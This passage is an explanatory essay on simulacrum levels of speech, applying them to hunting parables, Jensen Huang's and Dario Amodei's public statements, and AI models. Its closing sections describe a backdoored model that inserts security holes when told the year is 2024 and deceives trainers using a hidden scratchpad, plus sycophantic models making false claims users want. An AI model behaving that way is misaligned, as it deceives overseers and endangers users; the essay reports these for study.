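He gave a clearer example in the comments. A shaman blesses a lion hunt and declares that the hunters are safe from lions. Hunters who believed this might walk up to a lion and fight it alone, while those who ignored it might not come at all. They need to act as if they are protected when deciding whether to come, but as if they are unprotected when they meet the lion.

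Mowshowitz had already conceded part of this in 2020. On one way of grouping the levels, he wrote, level 3 can be a force for good, because people who aren't moved by the facts will still wash their hands or wear a mask to fit in. But he also argued that level 3 works against knowledge. Someone who repeats a group's false claim looks bad if others learn they knew it was false, and the easiest way to seem not to know something is not to know it. This is a problem for the shaman's hunters, who are supposed to keep an accurate idea of lions while hiding it. One of Wentworth's commenters described the later years of communist Poland, when ambitious people praised a system that everyone knew was rubbish, and a sincere believer would have been shunned.

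Level 1 speech can also organise a stag hunt. "I'll come if six others promise to come" is a sincere statement about what the speaker will do. The commenters discussed similar contracts for property developers, who have to get a bank, a builder and tenants to agree when each is waiting for the others. One of them pointed out that such promises are more expensive than a false but cheerful announcement, because the bank has to set money aside and the builder has to turn down other work while they wait. In another reply, a commenter accepted that people who insist on literal truth will probably be unusually bad at cooperating, but concluded that they should find another way to coordinate, because they would lose contact with reality at level 3.

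### Ways back

Elizabeth first wanted a button that would put everyone at level 1 all the time. No such button exists, and she came to doubt that it would be a good idea. Someone who refuses to notice the other levels will trust people they shouldn't, and is easily exploited by anyone who says "I'm only telling you this to make you better".

Danger can force people back to the facts. A commenter on Benquo's *Simulacra and Subjectivity* thought the levels run in a cycle, where level 5 is level 1 again and means "There's a lion right here". People at level 4 neglect their situation until it gets too bad to ignore. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a more dangerous lion made unreliable warnings worth heeding. But a warning isn't much use once the lion has arrived, and if people heed it in time, they may never find out that there was a lion. Some groups can also last a long time without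 understanding what they are doing. Hoffman first thought that a group entirely in world 4 would soon starve, but later accepted that in a forgiving environment people can keep themselves alive by going through the motions.

Hoffman puts more hope in competition between groups. An army that can map the terrain, the enemy and itself accurately should beat one that can't. He also thinks the leveraged buyouts of the 1980s, in which investors bought companies with borrowed money, removed a good deal of level 3 activity. In the lion example, a band of honest speakers loses 1 per trip and a band that ignores warnings loses 5, so honesty is a large advantage if the two bands are rivals. But a commenter on Benquo's post pointed out that inside a group, people who play at higher levels tend to beat those who don't. Competition between groups therefore works as a remedy only if bad groups fail faster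 than good ones decay. Hoffman gives no figures for armies or buyouts, and if Wentworth is right about T-Mobile, competition sometimes rewards level 3.

Technical fields seem to stay at level 1 better than most. Hoffman wondered whether other important subjects could become technical, and described economics as an attempt to do this for a large part of politics. Dagon was doubtful, arguing that terse, accurate talk is possible only where people have already agreed on their terms, and that even soldiers and emergency workers mostly use words to set off practised drills, not to pass on new ideas. Dagon thought precision will develop by itself where mistakes show up quickly and can't where they don't. Hoffman agreed that precision is hard to preserve when life is easy, and said this was already a known problem when Plato wrote the *Republic*.

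Elizabeth reports having a handful of relationships in which "I think you're being a coward" counts as information rather than a threat. Each took years of building trust, and the other person usually made the first move. She advises people to work out what they would need to feel secure while somebody confirms their worst fears about themselves, and then to ask for it, even if the request sounds strange. This approach doesn't scale to a large company, let alone a country.

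Strangers can still keep track of who is faking. If everyone knew exactly which speakers always warn of lions, they could ignore those speakers, and the other warnings would be fully reliable again. Even partial knowledge helps. When 30% of speakers always warn, a warning means only a 15% chance of a lion, which is too low to make staying home worthwhile. If listeners can recognise half of the false warners, a warning from anybody else means a 23% chance, which is high enough. Predators can't do the same with butterflies, because they can't learn to identify each one. Online reviews help customers keep track of shops in a similar way. In an older essay that a reviewer quoted under the stag hunt post, Wentworth said reviews were the only example he could think of where technology had made reputation work on a large scale.

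Somebody has to say who is faking, which is difficult because people tend to hear it as an attack. Hoffman proposes combining the record of who is faking with unconditional care for everyone involved, so that nobody has to make up a story about how useful they are. People who know they will be fed either way have less reason to falsely report a lion.

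## Judging what people and companies say about AI

Mowshowitz now writes mostly about AI, where much of the public information comes from people with something to sell. He explained the levels in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a 2024 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and called them the most neglected idea he had helped to develop. He advised listeners to stay at level 1 as much as possible, to seek out others who do the same, and to notice when somebody is at another level and give that person's statements less weight as claims about the facts. If people on social media are only showing loyalty to their side, there is no need to get angry about what they say.

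The host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that he often says things to influence people but wouldn't say them if they were false. Mowshowitz approved, and said most people usually talk at levels 1 and 2 together. His advice therefore can't mean ignoring everyone who has a motive, since that would leave almost nobody to listen to.

In Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit (with Zvi Mowshowitz)* (2023), Mowshowitz concluded that Anthony Fauci, who advised the US government on Covid-19, had been at level 2. Mowshowitz thought that when Fauci talked about vaccines, he said whatever he expected would get people vaccinated. Listeners who accept this reading can infer that Fauci wanted them to get vaccinated, but they need other evidence about how well the vaccine works.

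A LessWrong reader used the levels to criticize a post by Mowshowitz about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Mowshowitz had written that Altman "wants to build new chip factories" in the United Arab Emirates, as part of plans that might cost seven trillion dollars. The reader objected that we know only what Altman says he wants, and that it isn't clear at which level he is speaking. Seven trillion could be an honest estimate, or it could be an opening bid that makes one trillion sound modest. It is easy to leave out "says" even when you know this, as Mowshowitz did. In the same post, he called Altman very good at adjusting his answers to the setting.

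### Bounded distrust

Mowshowitz has a more detailed method for unreliable sources, which he calls bounded distrust: he works out which kinds of false or misleading statement a source will and won't make, and interprets what it says accordingly. He used it in April 2026 in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Nvidia designs the chips that many AI companies depend on, and Huang spent much of the interview arguing that it should be free to sell them to China. The post doesn't mention simulacrum levels, but it deals with the same problem.

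Mowshowitz starts with the speaker's record. He thinks Elon Musk often says things he knows to be untrue, so even a plain statement of fact from Musk is weak evidence. He thinks Huang makes bad, self-serving arguments but has generally avoided factual claims that others could prove false. Mowshowitz then considers Huang's motive, which is to sell chips. This suggests believing most of Huang's checkable facts, distrusting the conclusions he draws from them, and being careful with anything outsiders can't check.

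| What Huang said | Mowshowitz's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia doesn't make updated versions of older chips because of the research costs | Accepts it | Nvidia's engineers are better employed on the next chip |
| China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and has half of its AI researchers | Accepts the figures, rejects the conclusion | They don't show that China has all the chips and talent it needs |
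| Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC, can always count on each other | Learns little from it | Huang would say so even if it weren't true |
| Nvidia fills orders for scarce chips first come, first served | Doesn't believe it | Nvidia charged too little to satisfy everyone, and the pattern of deliveries doesn't fit |
| China has all the chips it needs | Rejects it | Chinese AI companies are visibly short of computing power |

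Mowshowitz also believes Huang's account of how Nvidia lost the AI company Anthropic to rival chips. Huang said he hadn't understood how much computing power Anthropic would need, so he didn't invest early, while Google and Amazon did. That is awkward for a chief executive to admit, which makes it easier to believe.

The remark about TSMC fails the LessWrong wiki's test, since Huang would have said the same thing if it were false. The 60% figure is misleading in a way that checking its accuracy would not reveal. Alec Stapp, one of the commentators Mowshowitz quotes, explains that the important measure is how many calculations the chips can do, not how many chips there are. By that measure, China has about 10% of America's computing power.

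Huang's claim that China has enough chips also conflicts with his other statements. He said that China has empty data centres with the power on, and Mowshowitz asks why they would be empty if China had chips to put in them. Huang also said that America has a hundred times as much computing power as anywhere else. None of these objections depends on knowing Huang's motives.

The same claim is a problem for Mowshowitz's method, because he first said that Huang doesn't make provably false factual claims, then called this one "simply flat out false". He did warn that a few statements came close to being provably false. But if exceptions like this don't count against the rule, the rule doesn't predict anything. Mowshowitz should presumably trust Huang's factual claims about China less from now on.

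Mowshowitz discloses that he owns Nvidia shares. He would profit if Nvidia sold more chips, so his criticism goes against his own interest, though only slightly if he is right that Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes.

Other listeners had similar complaints. The commentator Tenobrus wrote that Huang "simply does not care about the truth", which is close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, although Tenobrus mentions neither Frankfurt nor the levels. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* complained that he kept contradicting himself, which a listener can notice without any theory of why people speak.

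### A warning that may help the company giving it

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay proposing laws to slow the development of the most capable AI models. He wants compulsory risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Sacks and the critics below accuse Amodei of self-interest without mentioning simulacrum levels, so this report applies the levels to his proposal only as an illustration.

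On a level 1 reading, Amodei says AI is improving faster than companies can make it safe because he believes it. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he said he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He had also worked on the risks of AI in 2016, before Anthropic existed.

On a level 2 reading, Amodei wants lawmakers to believe the warning so that they pass rules that suit Anthropic. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs the industry to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. The blogger Rod Trent, in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), calls existential risk the company's marketing department. A kinder level 2 reading is that Amodei exaggerates because he thinks lawmakers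 won't act otherwise, like the speaker who calls a tiger a lion.

At level 3, the essay signals that Anthropic belongs with the people who take AI risk seriously. This helps the company because, Amodei writes, many of its recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. The same levels apply to Sacks, who may honestly think the plan is regulatory capture (level 1), want to defeat it (level 2), or be siding with other opponents of AI regulation (level 3).

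Amodei would benefit from the warning whether or not he believed it, so the benefit is weak evidence of what he believes. Suppose a listener starts with even odds that he believes it. A chief executive in his position might publish the essay 90% of the time if he believed the warning and 60% of the time if he didn't. The essay then raises the probability that he believes it to only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60), or 60%. Now suppose the company also makes a sacrifice that it would make 60% of the time if he believed the warning and 15% of the time if he didn't. The probability rises from 60% to about 86%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why sacrifices are better evidence of belief than statements are.

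Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This would be the right kind of evidence of sincerity if it came from somebody else. His support for a law is weaker evidence, because the leading company keeps its lead if every company has to wait. Anthropic's commitment to let evaluators work inside the company without waiting for a law is stronger evidence. Speaking out may also lose him goodwill. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that politicians increasingly see AI leaders as a liability, and Terry (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

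Private statements could be more conclusive. The level 1 reading would be hard to defend if emails came out showing Anthropic's executives laughing about the danger. What staff have said so far supports that reading. Trent reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and said that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk above 10% within ten years. Trent considers this part of the marketing, but someone resigning has little reason to advertise the company. These statements are still evidence more of what the staff believe than of what Amodei believes.

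Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret. It keeps building the technology it warns about, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. But he also argues that a pause is unworkable and that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first. Both a sincere believer in this argument and a cynic would keep building.

Amodei changed his position when AI sped up, as a level 1 speaker would, but his interests had changed at about the same time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A better test would be whether Amodei still wanted a slower pace if Anthropic fell behind, or stopped asking for one if AI turned out to be easy to control. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but at least one critic complains that the company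 has never clearly explained how it would decide this.

Amodei probably believes the warning, and it is probably good for business. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, interpret this and similar appeals from other AI companies as an admission that they don't trust themselves or each other. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes them and suggests that the companies may just want to block new competitors. Both interpretations could be true of the same company. Lawmakers can judge the plan without choosing between them, because they can work out from a bill's text which companies would have to comply and how much compliance would cost.

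### Motives that nobody can check

DirectedEvolution, the LessWrong reviewer who had rarely found the levels useful for predicting behavior, objected more broadly that people who use them usually start with a statement that isn't literally true, then supply a vague, unverifiable reason for it. Doing this properly would require knowing a lot about the speaker's psychology and how the speaker's institution works, which outsiders rarely do. The reviewer thought that people went straight from guesswork to campaigning without that knowledge.

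The reviewer compared this to analysing blitz chess, where each game lasts only a few minutes. A computer can find the mistakes afterwards, but working out why a bad move looked good to a hurried player teaches us little. People who are under pressure or whose pride is at stake also say whatever seems sensible at the time.

Mowshowitz thought Huang was angry and flailing in his interview, and gave several incompatible explanations for his arguments. In one place, he says that Huang doesn't understand how powerful AI will become, which would make him sincerely mistaken and at level 1. In another, he says that Huang does understand and is pretending not to, which would be level 2. He also suggests that Huang rejects any premise that would make him a loser, in which case Huang may be deceiving himself. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought that Huang wants China to depend on chips made in Taiwan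 so that it has less reason to attack the island, but can't say so. The interview doesn't show which explanation is right.

Raemon, the LessWrong moderator, accepted that nobody had made much of a case for the levels as an explanation. But he thought that if people keep running into particular kinds of nonsense, it is worth finding out why, to predict what will happen and to avoid being fooled. DirectedEvolution replied that they hadn't seen anybody do this rigorously.

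The objection seems right about confident verdicts on a single statement. It is weaker against bounded distrust, which makes checkable predictions about what kinds of claim a source will make. To test the simulacrum levels in a similar way, several people could independently sort AI executives' public statements by level, then see which executives correct themselves when the facts change. If the sorters couldn't agree, or if executives whose statements were rated level 1 were no quicker to correct themselves than the others, that would be strong evidence against the scheme.

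### AI models as speakers

Researchers can test what drives an AI model's answers more easily than what drove Huang's, because they can't rerun the interview but can ask a model the same question many times and change one thing. If they change the facts available to the model, a level 1 answer should change too. If they change only what the user hopes to hear, a level 1 answer should stay the same, but a level 2 answer may change.

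In his 2023 summary of the levels, Zvi Mowshowitz offered "What GPT-4 would say" as an alternative definition of level 4. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time. He told Clearer Thinking that language models often work by association, much like level 4, and that this explains both their nonsense and their surprising ability to pick things up. A commenter on the summary described level 4 as giving the answer an educated person would give, without knowing or caring whether any understanding is behind it, and handling follow-up questions the same way.

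If this were true of language models in general, their claims should have little to do with what they internally rate as true. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, however, most of the problem seems to have come from training the models to please users. The models already worked by association before this training, but they made far fewer false claims. The false claims were also what shoppers wanted to hear, which looks more like level 2 than level 4.

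An Anthropic experiment that Mowshowitz described to 80,000 Hours fits level 4 even less well. The researchers trained a model to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. They also gave it a scratchpad for its reasoning, which it treated as hidden from people. By Mowshowitz's rough figures, changing the year raised the rate of security holes from 3% to 50%, and ordinary safety training did little to remove the behaviour.

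The researchers then told the model that they would only deploy models that say the Moon landing was fake, and asked whether the landing was real. In one run, the model wrote in the scratchpad that it had to be deployed to achieve its goal, and answered that the landing was fake. In another run, it wrote that the question was a test of whether it would deceive people, and answered that the landing was real to hide from the trainer that it would.

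That answer is true but at level 2, and an honest model would have given the same one. Only the scratchpad shows the difference, and a model could mislead there too. This kind of planning is the opposite of Mowshowitz's level 4, where speakers have lost the ability to plan. The researchers trained the model to have a hidden goal, so the experiment shows that such answers are possible, not that they are common. The experiment is also old, and current models may behave differently.

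A LessWrong commenter suggested adding another level for AI systems that don't distinguish speech from other actions. A speaker at level 2 still works by changing what people believe, but such a system would produce whatever text best achieved its goals, which might be a string of characters that crashes the program reading it. The commenter argued that developers have to rule this out before they can rule out lying, because a system can't be honest with people unless it is communicating with them. Another user thought that language models probably learn the ordinary human idea of communication from their training text, and that further training can easily bring it out.
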